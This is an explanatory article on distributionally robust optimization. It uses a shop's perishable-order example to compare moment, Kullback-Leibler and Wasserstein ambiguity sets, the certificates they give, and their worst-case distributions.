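# Sizing ambiguity sets in distributionally robust optimization, and what happens when the truth lies outside the set

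## Deciding when the probabilities themselves are uncertain

Distributionally robust optimization is a method for choosing a decision when the result depends on chance and nobody knows the probabilities exactly. The decision maker specifies a set of probability distributions, any of which might be the true one, finds each available decision's worst average result across the set, and picks the decision whose worst average is least bad. The method developed in operations research, and statisticians and machine-learning researchers now use it too.

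Distributionally robust optimization lies between two older methods. Stochastic optimization takes one distribution as known and looks for the best average result under it. Robust optimization uses no probabilities and prepares for the worst of the values an uncertain quantity might take. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, treat both as special cases. The method reduces to stochastic optimization if the ambiguity set holds only the true distribution, and to robust optimization if the set holds every distribution over the possible values.

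### A shop with ten days of records

Suppose a shop decides each morning how many units of a perishable product to buy. Each unit costs 2 and sells for 10, and unsold units are worthless at closing time. If the shop orders q units and demand is D, the day's profit is 10 × min(q, D) − 2q. Demand on ten past days, sorted, was 70, 80, 80, 90, 100, 100, 110, 110, 120 and 140, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20.

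The obvious approach is to assume that those ten days are the full distribution of demand and give each a probability of 1/10. Statisticians call this the empirical distribution, and choosing the best decision under it is called sample average approximation. One more unit costs 2 and brings in 10 only on days when demand exceeds the order, so it raises expected profit if it would sell on more than two of the ten days. For orders between 100 and 110, it would sell on four days. Between 110 and 120, it would sell only on the days with demand of 120 and 140, which is exactly break-even, and above 120 it would sell on only one day.

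| Order | Average units sold | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 92 | 720 |
| 110 | 96 | 740 |
| 115 | 97 | 740 |
| 120 | 98 | 740 |
| 130 | 99 | 730 |

Every order from 110 to 120 therefore earns 740 on average over these data, so we assume the shop orders the midpoint, 115.

### The optimizer's curse

The figure of 740 comes from the same ten days used to choose the order, and figures of that kind are too high on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. It arises because choosing the option with the highest estimate tends to favour one whose error is positive. In their illustration, three options all have a true value of zero, and an analyst estimates each with an independent error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chosen option disappoints by that much on average.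 With 30 options the disappointment grows to about two standard deviations, according to a textbook passage that *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes.

The same thing happens to a shop with only one day of records. Suppose true demand is 80 or 120 with equal probability. If that day showed 80, the shop orders 80 and correctly expects a profit of 640. If it showed 120, the shop orders 120 and expects 960, but the true average is 760, because half the time 40 units go to waste. Over both cases, the shop expects an average of 800 and receives 700. A shop that knew the true probabilities would order 120 and average 760, the best possible result, which is less than the 800 expected here but more than the 700 received.

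Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019) prove the general version in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*. For any fixed decision, the average loss over a random sample equals the true expected loss on average. But the optimizer picks the decision with the smallest average loss in each sample, so the loss it predicts is, on average, no larger than the best loss achievable with full knowledge of the distribution. The true loss of the chosen decision is never smaller than that best loss. The paper calls the gap between the predicted and true losses post-decision disappointment.

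More data shrinks the gap between the predicted and true loss, but *Smoothed $f$-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) notes that the probability of the true loss exceeding the predicted one does not vanish as the sample grows. Even for an order fixed in advance, a large sample underestimates the loss about half the time, though by less than a small sample would.

Applied work regularly overstates the gains from optimizing with estimated models. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) simulates assigning refugees to cities to raise employment, in a setting where no assignment can beat a random one. A published matching algorithm, evaluated by its own published procedure, still shows gains of around 60%. For the real problem, researchers had reported gains of 22% to 75%. The paper also examines 55 *Management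 Science* papers that estimate a model, optimize with it and report an improvement. In 53 of them, the improvement was calculated with a model of the same structure as the one used to make the decision, and in 35 with the identical model. More data would not remove all of the error, because a model of the wrong form stays wrong with unlimited data. The paper shows that spurious gains can survive even when one half of the data is used to choose the policy and the other half to evaluate it.

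Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy that starts from a prior distribution over the true values and pulls each estimate toward it, pulling noisier estimates further. This remedy is only as good as the prior, and someone who is unsure of the probabilities may be just as unsure of the prior. Distributionally robust optimization changes the decision problem rather than adjusting the estimates.

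### The min-max formula

In its general form, which Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, put at the head of their survey of the field, the problem is

$$\min_{x \in X} \; \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\ell(x, \xi)\right]$$

It is easiest to read from the inside out. The Greek letter ξ is the uncertain quantity, here the day's demand. The decision is x, here the order, and ℓ(x, ξ) is the loss when decision x meets outcome ξ. For the shop, the loss is the profit with its sign reversed. P is one probability distribution for ξ, and the symbol 𝔼 with subscript P stands for the average under that distribution. The curly 𝒫 is the ambiguity set, the collection of distributions against which the decision maker wants protection. The inner maximum finds the member of the set under which x does worst, its worst-case distribution. X is the list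 of allowed decisions, and the outer minimum picks the one whose worst average loss is smallest. (Mathematicians often write inf and sup for min and max, to cover cases where no best or worst case is actually attained.)

Distributionally robust optimization finds the worst-case distribution for each candidate decision before comparing the decisions, so it can't choose one just because it performs well under a single convenient guess at the distribution.

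Suppose the shop's ambiguity set contains only two distributions: the ten records as they stand, and the same records with every demand lowered by 20, in case business slackens. An order of 115 earns an average of 740 a day under the first and 565 under the second. An order of 100 earns 720 and 580. No order has a worst-case average above 580, and of the orders that reach it (90 to 100), 100 earns the most if the records turn out to be right. The robust shop therefore orders 100, which earns 20 a day less than 115 under the records but 15 a day more if business slackens.

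### What the method guarantees, and in what sense

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, use two terms for judging such a decision. Let x̂ be a decision computed from N data points and P* the true distribution. The out-of-sample performance of x̂ is its average loss under P*, meaning on new data not used to choose it. Nobody can compute this, because P* is unknown. The method does give the optimal value of the min-max problem, Ĵ, called the certificate, which is an upper bound on the decision's average loss under any distribution in the set. In terms of profit, the certificate is a floor, which is 580 in the two-distribution example.

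A certificate can be wrong, because a different ten days would have produced a different set, a different order and a different bound. Reliability is the probability, over all the datasets that the true distribution might have produced, that the certificate holds. A typical requirement is

$$\Pr\left\{\mathbb{E}_{P^*}\left[\ell(\hat{x}, \xi)\right] \le \hat{J}\right\} \ge 1 - \beta$$

with β a small number such as 0.05. Coverage is the probability, over the same datasets, that the ambiguity set contains P*. *From Data to Decisions* (2017) works with the opposite of reliability, the probability that the true loss exceeds the predicted one, under the name out-of-sample disappointment, and shows that the plain sample average fails to keep it small.

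The certificate is the largest loss under any distribution in the set, so if the set contains P*, the loss under P* can't exceed the certificate. A set with 95% coverage therefore has a certificate with at least 95% reliability.

The certificate can hold even when the true distribution lies outside the set. Suppose true demand were the ten records with every value lower by 10, a distribution that the shop's two-member set does not contain. An order of 100 would then average 660, which is still above the floor of 580. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn similarly note that, for their own sets, the worst-case value may still bound the best achievable loss when the set does not contain the true distribution. They give this as one reason why a set sized to guarantee coverage tends to be over-conservative.

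High reliability alone is also easy to achieve. A shop that assumed only that demand never falls below 70 would order 70 and could certify earnings of 560 a day with complete confidence. But it would earn only 560 a day, while an order of 115 averages 740 over the records. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn therefore aim for both high reliability and a low certificate on the loss. Ideally they would minimize the out-of-sample loss itself, but that depends on the unknown P*.

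A robust decision with a valid certificate will not necessarily beat the ordinary sample average approximation (SAA) decision on new data. *A data-driven approach to beating SAA out-of-sample* (2021) analyses how expected reward on new data changes as the decision maker moves slightly away from the SAA decision. Depending on the problem, the improvement comes from optimizing for either the worst or the most favourable nearby distribution. Someone who wants a reliable lower bound on reward may therefore need a different decision from someone who wants the highest average reward, even with the same data.

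### Where the idea came from

The worst-case rule is older than its use on sets of distributions. In 1950 the statistician Abraham Wald recommended the minimax solution, the one with the smallest worst-case loss, when a prior distribution does not exist or the experimenter does not know it. When results are measured as gains, the same rule is called maximin and selects the option whose worst result is best.

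Economists came to the problem through a dispute over whether unknown probabilities differ in kind from known ones. Frank Knight argued in 1921 that they do, and separated measurable "risk" from unmeasurable "uncertainty". Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage made the best case for the opposing view by arguing that a person's bets reveal numerical degrees of belief, even where no statistics exist, if the bets follow certain consistency rules. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, replied with choices in which reasonable people break those rules and, on reflection, don't want to follow them.

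Ellsberg's best-known example uses two urns of 100 balls, each ball red or black. Urn A holds 50 of each colour, and the mix in urn B is unknown. A correct bet on the colour of a drawn ball wins 100 dollars. Many people are indifferent between red and black within either urn, yet prefer any bet on A to any bet on B. No probabilities fit this pattern. Preferring a bet on black from A to one on black from B implies that black has less than an even chance in B. The same preference for red implies that red also has less than an even chance in B, but the two chances must add up to one. In Ellsberg's account, people act as if the bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates, but they do not expect the worst.

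*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, working paper 1986, published 1989) turned this into a theory. The decision maker holds a set of priors and values each bet by its lowest expected utility over the set. If the set for urn B runs from 40 to 60 black balls and utility is measured in dollars, a bet on either colour is worth 40 dollars on urn B and 50 on urn A. The decision maker therefore prefers to bet on urn A whichever the colour, which is the pattern Ellsberg described.

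The two economists proved that preferences take this form exactly when they satisfy a short list of axioms, two of them distinctive. Certainty independence requires that a decision maker who prefers one option to another still prefers it after both are mixed, in the same proportion, with the same constant option, whose outcome does not depend on the unknown state. Uncertainty aversion requires that a mixture of two equally good options be at least as good as either one. This second axiom is plausible in the urn example because tossing a coin to choose which colour to back in urn B gives an exactly even chance of winning whatever the urn contains. The theorem yields a set that represents a given person's preferences, but it does not determine which set a person with ten days of sales records ought to hold.

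Operations researchers had by then used such sets for decades. Herbert Scarf's *A Min-Max Solution of an Inventory Problem* (1958) considered a shop like the one above that knew only the mean and variance of demand, and found the order with the highest worst-case expected profit over all distributions with that mean and variance. Erick Delage and Yinyu Ye named the approach distributionally robust optimization in 2010. Because very different distributions can share a mean and a variance, later researchers also built sets from all distributions within some distance (the radius) of a single best guess (the nominal distribution). They measured distance by how much one distribution reweights another (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) or by how far probability must move to turn one into the other (the Wasserstein distance).

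Anyone who uses an ambiguity set, of whatever kind, has to decide how large to make it and consider what happens if the truth lies outside it. The shop that prepared for a fall of 20 in demand certified average earnings of at least 580 a day. If demand falls by 30, its order of 100 averages 490 and the certificate is false. If the shop had prepared for a fall of 30, the highest floor it could have certified would have been 500. Of the orders that reach that floor, 90 earns the most if the old records are right, and it earns only 680 a day.

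## Choosing which distributions the set may contain

The shop's two-member ambiguity set was small enough to check by hand. Sets built from data usually contain infinitely many distributions, and the shop would have to find the worst of them for every order it considers. Moment sets, Kullback-Leibler sets and Wasserstein sets are the standard choices because finding their worst distribution reduces to an ordinary optimization problem. The three types contain very different distributions, so the same ten records can lead to different certificates and sometimes to different orders.

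Kuhn and colleagues describe the search for the worst distribution as the move of a fictitious opponent. Duality replaces this search with a minimization over a few extra numbers, called multipliers. Any allowed values of the multipliers give a bound that holds for every distribution in the set, so a solver that stops early still returns a valid bound, though a looser one. Under mild conditions, the best multipliers give the worst case exactly. Because the shop is also minimizing its loss, the solver can choose the order and the multipliers together.

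The examples below use the order of 115, which earns 740 a day on average over the records. With that order, a day with demand D earns 10D − 230 if D is at most 115, and 920 if D is higher.

### Moment sets

A moment set contains every distribution that shares stated averages. The simplest useful one fixes a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, as Scarf did in 1958. For a fixed decision with loss ℓ(ξ), the worst case over this set is

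$$\min_{\lambda_0,\lambda_1,\lambda_2}\; \lambda_0+\lambda_1\mu+\lambda_2(\mu^2+\sigma^2)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lambda_0+\lambda_1\xi+\lambda_2\xi^2\ge \ell(\xi)\ \text{ for every } \xi$$

The constraint describes a parabola that is never below the loss. Its average height depends only on the mean and the variance, so it is the same under every distribution in the set, and none of them can have an average loss above it. The minimization is over the average heights of all such parabolas.

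For the shop, the mean is 100 and the standard deviation is 20. The parabola has to stay below the profit curve, and the best one for an order of 115 is 920 − 0.1 × (D − 140)², which touches the curve at demands of 90 and 140. The average of (D − 140)² is 20² + 40² = 2,000 under any distribution in the set, so the parabola averages 920 − 200 = 720, and the shop can certify an average profit of 720 a day. The bound is exact, because demand of 90 on four days in five and 140 on the fifth has the right mean and standard deviation, and the shop then averages exactly 720. No other order has a higher worst-case average profit over this set, so the robust shop orders the same 115 as the shop that trusts its records.

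That two-value distribution assigns no probability to a demand of 70 or 80, yet the shop has seen both. The moment set still includes it because the set depends only on the mean and standard deviation of the ten records. The set also includes a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, under which the order earns about 744.

More records do not solve this. With unlimited data the shop would know the mean and variance exactly, and the two-value distribution would still be in the set. If true demand followed the pattern of the ten records, the order would still earn 740 and the certificate would still be 720.

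Adding or removing a moment changes the set a good deal. A shop that knew only the mean would have to allow for zero demand on almost every day and enormous demand on a rare one. The average profit on an order of 115 could then be arbitrarily close to −230, a loss of the full cost of the stock. Higher moments would exclude more of the odd distributions, but according to Kuhn and colleagues the resulting problems are in general NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method for solving them all.

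In practice the mean and variance are themselves estimates. The set that Delage and Ye proposed in 2010 allows for errors in both. With an estimated mean $\hat\mu$ and covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$, it contains every distribution P that satisfies

$$(\mathbb{E}_P[\xi]-\hat\mu)^{\top}\hat\Sigma^{-1}(\mathbb{E}_P[\xi]-\hat\mu)\le\gamma_1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_P\big[(\xi-\hat\mu)(\xi-\hat\mu)^{\top}\big]\preceq\gamma_2\hat\Sigma$$

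γ₁ limits the squared distance, in standard deviations, between the true mean and the estimate. γ₂ caps the spread around the estimated mean in every direction. For the shop, γ₁ = 0.0625 allows a mean anywhere from 95 to 105, and γ₂ = 1.3125 allows an average squared deviation from 100 of up to 525 instead of 400. The opponent can now choose the worst mean and variance as well as the worst shape, and the certificate for 115 falls from 720 to 670. The set still leaves out the slack-business distribution, in which every demand is 20 lower. Including it would require γ₁ of at least 1 and γ₂ of at least 2.

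Delage and Ye showed how to choose γ₁ and γ₂ so that the set contains the true distribution with any desired probability. Their theorem, as restated in *Data-Driven Robust Optimization* (2014), requires a known limit on how many standard deviations the uncertain quantity can fall from its mean. Someone with very heavy-tailed data may have no such limit. As data accumulate, γ₁ can fall toward 0 and γ₂ toward 1, but the set then shrinks only to the distributions with the true mean and at most the true variance.

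Moment sets are attractive mainly for computational reasons. For many common losses, the condition that the parabola stay above the loss becomes a matrix constraint, which gives a semidefinite program that standard solvers can handle. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn point out that such a problem can be easier to solve than the same problem with a known distribution, because computing an exact average over many uncertain quantities is very hard.

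### Kullback-Leibler sets

A Kullback-Leibler (KL) set keeps all ten records. If the nominal distribution $\hat P$ gives outcome i the probability $\hat p_i$, the set of radius r contains every P with

$$\mathrm{KL}(P,\hat P)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{\hat p_i}\;\le\; r$$

Swapping the two arguments changes the divergence and the resulting set. Here the candidate distribution $P$ comes first and the nominal distribution $\hat P$ second. If $P$ assigns positive probability to an outcome that has zero probability under $\hat P$, the divergence is infinite.

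Hu and Hong (2013) showed that when the nominal distribution is normal and the loss is linear, the worst-case distribution is the same normal curve with its mean shifted by √(2r) standard deviations. A radius of r = 0.5 therefore shifts the mean by one standard deviation, and r = 0.02 shifts it by a fifth of one.

For a general loss, the worst case over the set is

$$\inf_{\lambda>0}\; \lambda r+\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\left[e^{\ell(\xi)/\lambda}\right]$$

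When λ is large, the second term is close to the ordinary average loss. When λ is small, the exponential magnifies the largest losses until they dominate the average. The term λr penalizes a large λ, more heavily when the radius is large, so a wider set leads to a smaller λ and more weight on bad outcomes.

The distribution that produces this worst case has a simple form, which *Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization with Causal and Continuous Structure* (2026) restates from Hu and Hong. When the nominal distribution is the empirical one, record i receives the probability

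$$p_i^*=\frac{e^{\ell_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\lambda}}$$

where ℓᵢ is the loss on that record. Equal steps in loss multiply the probability by equal factors. For the shop with an order of 115 and a radius of 0.5, λ is about 144, which means that a day's probability doubles for each 100 of profit it falls short of another day. The day with demand of 70 goes from a probability of 10% to 37%, and the day with 140 goes from 10% to under 2%. The order then averages 586. Unlike the moment set, this one changes the shop's decision: an order of about 96 has the highest worst case, at 604.

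Whatever its radius, the set contains only distributions over demands the shop has recorded. The worst of these is a demand of 70 every day, under which the order earns 470. The set includes it at any radius above log 10 ≈ 2.3. A demand of 60 would reduce the day's profit to 370, but the shop has never recorded one, so increasing the radius doesn't guard against it.

KL divergence also ignores how far apart outcomes are. Moving the probability of the 140 day onto the 120 day counts as much as moving it onto the 70 day. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn state that, in general, the worst case over a KL set depends only on how the losses are distributed. Ignoring distance is harmless if the shop's recorded days will recur with different frequencies, but it does not suit a gradual slide in demand.

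**Reversing the divergence.** Putting the nominal distribution $\hat P$ first in the KL divergence gives the set of all P with KL($\hat P$, P) ≤ r, which Kuhn and colleagues call the likelihood ambiguity set. If $\hat P$ is the empirical distribution of N records, the set contains every P that gives the observed data at least $e^{-rN}$ times the probability that $\hat P$ gives them.

Every recorded value must now keep some probability, because the divergence is infinite otherwise. But the probabilities of the recorded values need not add up to one, and the remainder can go to any outcome, seen or unseen. The remainder can be as large as 1 − $e^{-r}$, which is about 1% at a radius of 0.01 and 39% at 0.5. Solving the duality theorem of Kuhn and colleagues for one of its two multipliers gives the worst case as

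$$\min_{\alpha\,\ge\,\sup\ell}\; \alpha-e^{-r}\exp\left(\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\left[\log(\alpha-\ell(\xi))\right]\right)$$

The exponential of the average logarithm is the geometric mean of the distances between the recorded losses and a ceiling α. This ceiling must be at least the largest loss over all possible outcomes, recorded or not. If the loss has no upper limit, the worst case is infinite, so the set is useless.

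The shop must therefore state what demand is possible. At a radius of 0.5, the certificate for the order of 115 is about 350 if demand could be zero, and 569 if the shop is sure that demand never falls below 60. In the original direction, it was 586 regardless of what demand the shop considered possible.

A KL set centred on the empirical distribution cannot contain a continuous true distribution, meaning one that spreads probability smoothly and gives none to any single point. If the candidate is the first argument of the divergence, every member of the set puts all its probability on the recorded points. If the nominal distribution is first, every member gives positive probability to each recorded point. A continuous distribution does neither, so coverage is zero for any radius and any data, as Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn note. If demand takes only whole-number values, a set with the candidate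 first can contain the truth only once every possible demand has occurred at least once, and ten days of records fall far short of that.

One remedy is to centre the set on a smooth nominal distribution, such as a normal curve fitted to the records. The set then contains continuous distributions, but it depends on the choice of curve. The other response is that the set may not need to contain the true distribution. Kuhn and colleagues report a 2019 result by Henry Lam on likelihood sets centred on the data. If the radius shrinks in proportion to 1/N, the worst-case loss is, for large samples, the least conservative upper confidence bound on the expected loss at a given confidence level. Zero coverage is therefore no reason to reject the set for someone who wants only a reliable bound on the expected loss of one decision. It is a stronger objection for someone who wants the set itself to describe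 which distributions are plausible, for instance to reuse it in several problems.

These problems are not hard to solve. Aharon Ben-Tal and colleagues showed in 2013 that the opponent's problem is a finite convex program when the nominal distribution is discrete. *Conic Reformulations for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization and Applications* (2020) proves that the divergence can be expressed with the exponential cone, a standard type of constraint, so solvers built for that cone can handle these problems.

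### Wasserstein sets

Kuhn and colleagues picture the Wasserstein distance as the least work needed to reshape one pile of sand into another. Formally,

$$W(P,\hat P)=\min_{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{\gamma}\big[\,\|\xi-\hat\xi\|\,\big]$$

where γ ranges over the transport plans, the joint distributions of ξ and ξ̂ in which ξ follows P and ξ̂ follows $\hat P$. The set of radius r contains every P with W(P, $\hat P$) ≤ r.

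Changing the shop's slowest day from 70 to 50 moves a probability of 1/10 by 20 units, so the new distribution is at distance 2 from the records. Lowering every day's demand by 20 gives a distance of 20. Both distributions include demands that the shop has never seen, so the KL set excludes them at any radius. The Wasserstein set limits how far probability moves on average, so the mean can't change by more than the radius, and a set of radius 5 contains no distribution with a mean below 95. The Wasserstein set doesn't limit the variance, because a tiny amount of probability can move very far.

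The worst case over the set is

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\; \lambda r+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{\xi}\big\{\ell(\xi)-\lambda\|\xi-\hat\xi_i\|\big\}$$

Here λ is the penalty per unit of distance. For each recorded value ξ̂ᵢ, the opponent looks for the outcome with the greatest loss after subtracting λ times its distance from ξ̂ᵢ. The term λr is the penalty for using the whole transport budget r.

When a recorded demand is below the shop's order of 115, each unit by which the opponent lowers it adds 10 to the loss and incurs a penalty of λ.

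- If λ is 10 or more, moving never pays. The sum stays at the average loss over the records, −740, and the total is −740 + λr. The best choice in this range is λ = 10, giving −740 + 10r.
- If λ is slightly below 10, it pays to move all eight of those days down to a demand of zero. Their demands add up to 740, or 74 per recorded day, so the sum rises by 74 for each unit by which λ falls short of 10. The budget term falls by only r. As long as r is below 74, the total gets worse.

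The worst-case loss is therefore −740 + 10r, and the certificate for an order of 115 is

$$740-10r$$

A radius of 5 gives 690 and a radius of 20 gives 540, a fall of 10 per unit of radius. The 10 is the selling price, since each unit of demand lost on a day when the shop could have met it is one sale fewer. Under the slack-business distribution, which also uses a budget of 20, the shop earns 565, because part of the fall in demand happens on the two busiest days, when the shop sells out anyway. Kuhn and colleagues prove more generally that if the loss is convex and the uncertain quantity can take any value, the worst-case average loss is the nominal average loss plus the radius times the steepest slope of the loss.

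The steepest slope is the same for every order the shop might place. The set therefore lowers the certificates of all the sensible orders by the same amount, so the shop gets a valid floor but has no reason to move away from 115 at any radius up to 74. In other problems the slope depends on the decision. For an investor whose loss is linear in asset returns, it depends on how the money is divided, and concentrated portfolios incur a higher penalty. Kuhn and colleagues cite a 2012 proof by Georg Pflug, Alois Pichler and David Wozabal that as the radius grows without limit, the best portfolio splits the money equally among all the assets.

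**The choice of distance.** The radius has no meaning until someone chooses a distance. Suppose the shop thinks falls in demand are harder to cause than rises, and counts each unit of fall as two units against the radius. With the same records and the same order, the certificate becomes 740 − 5r. The definition in Kuhn and colleagues allows falls and rises to be weighted differently. With several uncertain quantities, the choice is harder to avoid, because adding a change in demand to a change in temperature requires deciding how many units of demand count as much as one degree.

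The exponent p is another choice. The p-Wasserstein distance averages the p-th power of the distance moved and takes the p-th root, so long moves count for more as p grows. For radii up to 5, the shop's certificate is 740 − 10r with p = 1 and about 740 − 8.9r with p = 2. In the limit of infinite p, where no probability may move further than r, it is 740 − 8r. At the other extreme, if every move counts the same regardless of length, the distance becomes the total variation distance, which belongs to the same family as KL divergence and also ignores how far apart outcomes are.

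**Implausible members.** The opponent may use the budget wherever it does most harm. With a radius of 5, that could mean lowering every demand by 5, or cutting the slowest day from 70 to 20 and leaving the rest alone. Papagoudis and Boskos (2026), in *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, argue that a single global budget lets in distributions that are very unlikely to have produced the data. They divide the possible outcomes into regions and give each its own budget, which can't be used for large changes in another region. In their simulations, this can lead to better decisions than an ordinary Wasserstein set. They set the budgets by computation, and no theorem yet shows how large the budgets should be for a given number of records.

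High dimension causes a related problem. *Structured Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Chaouach, Oomen and Boskos, 2023) gives a standard bound under which the radius needed for a fixed coverage shrinks like N to the power −1/max(d, 2p), where N is the number of samples, d is the number of uncertain quantities and p is the order of the Wasserstein distance. With p = 1 and one quantity, halving the radius takes four times as much data. With ten quantities, it takes about a thousand times as much. If the quantities are independent, Chaouach and colleagues build a small Wasserstein set for each and combine them, which excludes distributions with spurious dependence between the quantities and restores a faster rate. This helps only if the quantities really are independent, which a shop selling umbrellas and ice cream should not assume, because the weather affects demand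 for both.

Wasserstein problems used to require global optimization methods with no guarantee of finding the best answer. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn proved that the worst case can be found by solving a finite convex program whenever the loss is the maximum of finitely many concave functions. If the loss is also piecewise linear, as the shop's is, and the distance is one of two common types, the program is linear. The problem can still be hard for losses outside these classes.

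### Which set for which error

The choice should depend on what the decision maker expects to be wrong. A new shop that has a trade association's figures for the mean and spread of demand, but no records, can build only a moment set. If roadworks are going to make slow days more common without making them any slower, a KL set fits, since only the frequencies of the recorded demands change. If a competitor opens next door and takes a few customers every day, all the demands shift to values that may not be in the records, and a Wasserstein set is the natural choice. The likelihood set is an intermediate case, for a shop that trusts its records but suspects they are missing a rare bad day.

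| | Moment set (Delage and Ye) | KL set, candidate first | Likelihood set, nominal first | Wasserstein set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can it contain an unseen outcome? | Yes | No | Yes, with total probability up to 1 − $e^{-r}$ | Yes, at a cost per unit of distance |
| Can it contain a continuous truth when centred on data? | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Does it shrink as data grow? | Only to the distributions with the true mean and no more than the true variance | Yes, to a single distribution, if the radius goes to zero | Yes, to a single distribution, if the radius goes to zero | Yes, but slowly with many uncertain quantities |
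| How hard is it to solve? | Semidefinite program for many losses; NP-hard in general with higher moments | Convex program with exponential cones | Convex program; needs the largest possible loss | Linear or convex program for many losses; hard for some others |
| Which error does it suit? | Only a mean and a spread are known | Known outcomes occur with the wrong frequencies | The records miss a rare outcome within a known range | The values themselves are off, through measurement error or a moderate shift |

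## Finding the worst-case distribution and recognizing excess caution

The solver that computes a certificate can usually return the worst-case distribution, under which the chosen order earns exactly the certified amount. The shop should look at this distribution before trusting the order, because it shows what the shop is giving up profit to guard against. If nobody who knows the business would find the distribution plausible, the set may be too wide, although the order can still be a good one.

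### Scarf's rule

Scarf's shop knows only the mean and standard deviation of demand. Its average sales equal average demand minus average unmet demand, and every distribution in the set has an average demand of 100. The worst-case distribution is therefore the one with the highest average unmet demand.

On a day with demand D, an order of q leaves ½(|D − q| + D − q) units unmet. The average of D − q is 100 − q under every distribution in the set. The average of |D − q| is at most the square root of the average of (D − q)², and that average is (q − 100)² + 20². So average unmet demand is at most

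$$\tfrac12\left(\sqrt{(q-100)^2+20^2}-(q-100)\right)$$

For an order of 115, the square root is 25 and the bound is 5. The shop therefore sells at least 95 units a day on average and earns at least 950 − 230 = 720, the same certificate as from the parabola.

A distribution reaches this bound only if |D − q| is the same every day, which here means that demand is always 25 above or 25 below the order. With a mean of 100, this gives the worst case found earlier, 90 with probability 0.8 and 140 with probability 0.2. Other orders have other worst cases:

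| Order | Worst-case demand | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 on 50% of days, 120 on 50% | 700 |
| 110 | 88 on 72% of days, 132 on 28% | 718 |
| 115 | 90 on 80% of days, 140 on 20% | 720 |
| 120 | 92 on 85% of days, 148 on 15% | 719 |
| 130 | 94 on 92% of days, 166 on 8% | 710 |

The best order has a short formula, which Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018), in *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor*, restate from Scarf. Let η be one minus the ratio of cost to price, which is 0.8 for the shop. Then

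$$q^*=\mu+\frac{\sigma}{2}\cdot\frac{2\eta-1}{\sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}}=100+10\times\frac{0.6}{0.4}=115$$

The formula applies when η is above σ²/(μ² + σ²), about 0.04 for the shop. Below that threshold the rule is to order nothing.

Of the orders in the table, only 115 would still be optimal if the shop knew the worst-case distribution for its order. If the shop ordered 100 and learned that demand was 80 or 120 with equal probability, it would regret the order, since 120 units would earn 760 instead of 700. Under the worst case for 115, an extra unit costs 2 and sells for 10 on one day in five, so every order from 90 to 140 earns the same 720, and no order earns more.

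### Why the worst case has so few demands

The parabola from the duality argument also explains the two points. A distribution can bring the shop's average profit down to 720 only if it puts all its probability where the parabola touches the profit curve. That curve consists of two straight pieces, and the parabola touches each piece once.

Likewise, if the set fixes m averages, the opponent needs at most m + 1 points, because finding the worst distribution is a linear program with m + 1 equality constraints. Tsang and Shehadeh, in *On the Trade-Off Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity*, note that the worst-case distributions over many popular sets have few points even when true demand is continuous, and see this as one reason robust decisions are often too cautious.

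A KL set is one exception, because it keeps every recorded demand and changes only the weights. Another is in *Reconciling Risk-Aversion Paradoxes in the Distribution-Free Newsvendor Problem* (2025), which keeps the mean-and-variance set but makes the shop risk-averse, using a function that gives bad outcomes extra weight. For some of these functions, the worst-case distribution spreads over a range of low demands and puts the rest of its probability on a single point above the order.

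### How the Wasserstein opponent moves the records

In a Wasserstein set the opponent starts from the records and moves them one by one. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show how to compute the moves when the loss is the largest of K concave functions ℓ₁, …, ℓ_K. The opponent may split record i into K pieces, with shares α_ik that add up to one, and send piece k to a new value ξ_ik:

$$\max\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_{ik}\,\ell_k(\xi_{ik})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_{ik}\,\|\xi_{ik}-\hat\xi_i\|\le r$$

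Replacing the product of each share and its displacement with a single variable makes this a convex program, which a standard solver can handle. The shop's loss is the larger of two linear functions, one for days when stock is left over and one for days when the shop sells out, so each record splits into at most two pieces.

At a radius of 5, the opponent can reduce the payoff from ordering 115 to 690 by cutting demand on only the slowest day, or by cutting it by 6.25 on each of the eight days with demand of 110 or less. A solver returns only one of the many worst cases, so the shop should not read much into which day it picked.

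Splitting occurs at much larger radii. If the shop kept its order of 115 at a radius of 80, the opponent would first send all eight of those days to zero, using 74 of the budget. It would use the remaining 6 to send half of the 120 day's probability to zero, leaving the other half in place.

Sometimes no worst-case distribution exists. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give an example with a single record at 0 and a loss of max(0, ξ − 1), as when a business pays a penalty for each unit of demand above its capacity. Moving a probability of 1/k to the value kr uses the whole budget and produces an average loss of r − 1/k, which approaches r as k grows but never reaches it. The certificate then protects against ever rarer and larger events. A worst case always exists if the range of possible outcomes is bounded or the loss is concave.

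### Checking a worst case against the records

A simple check is to calculate how likely the records would be if the worst-case distribution were true. Scarf's worst case for 115 fails this check because it gives zero probability to eight of the ten recorded demands.

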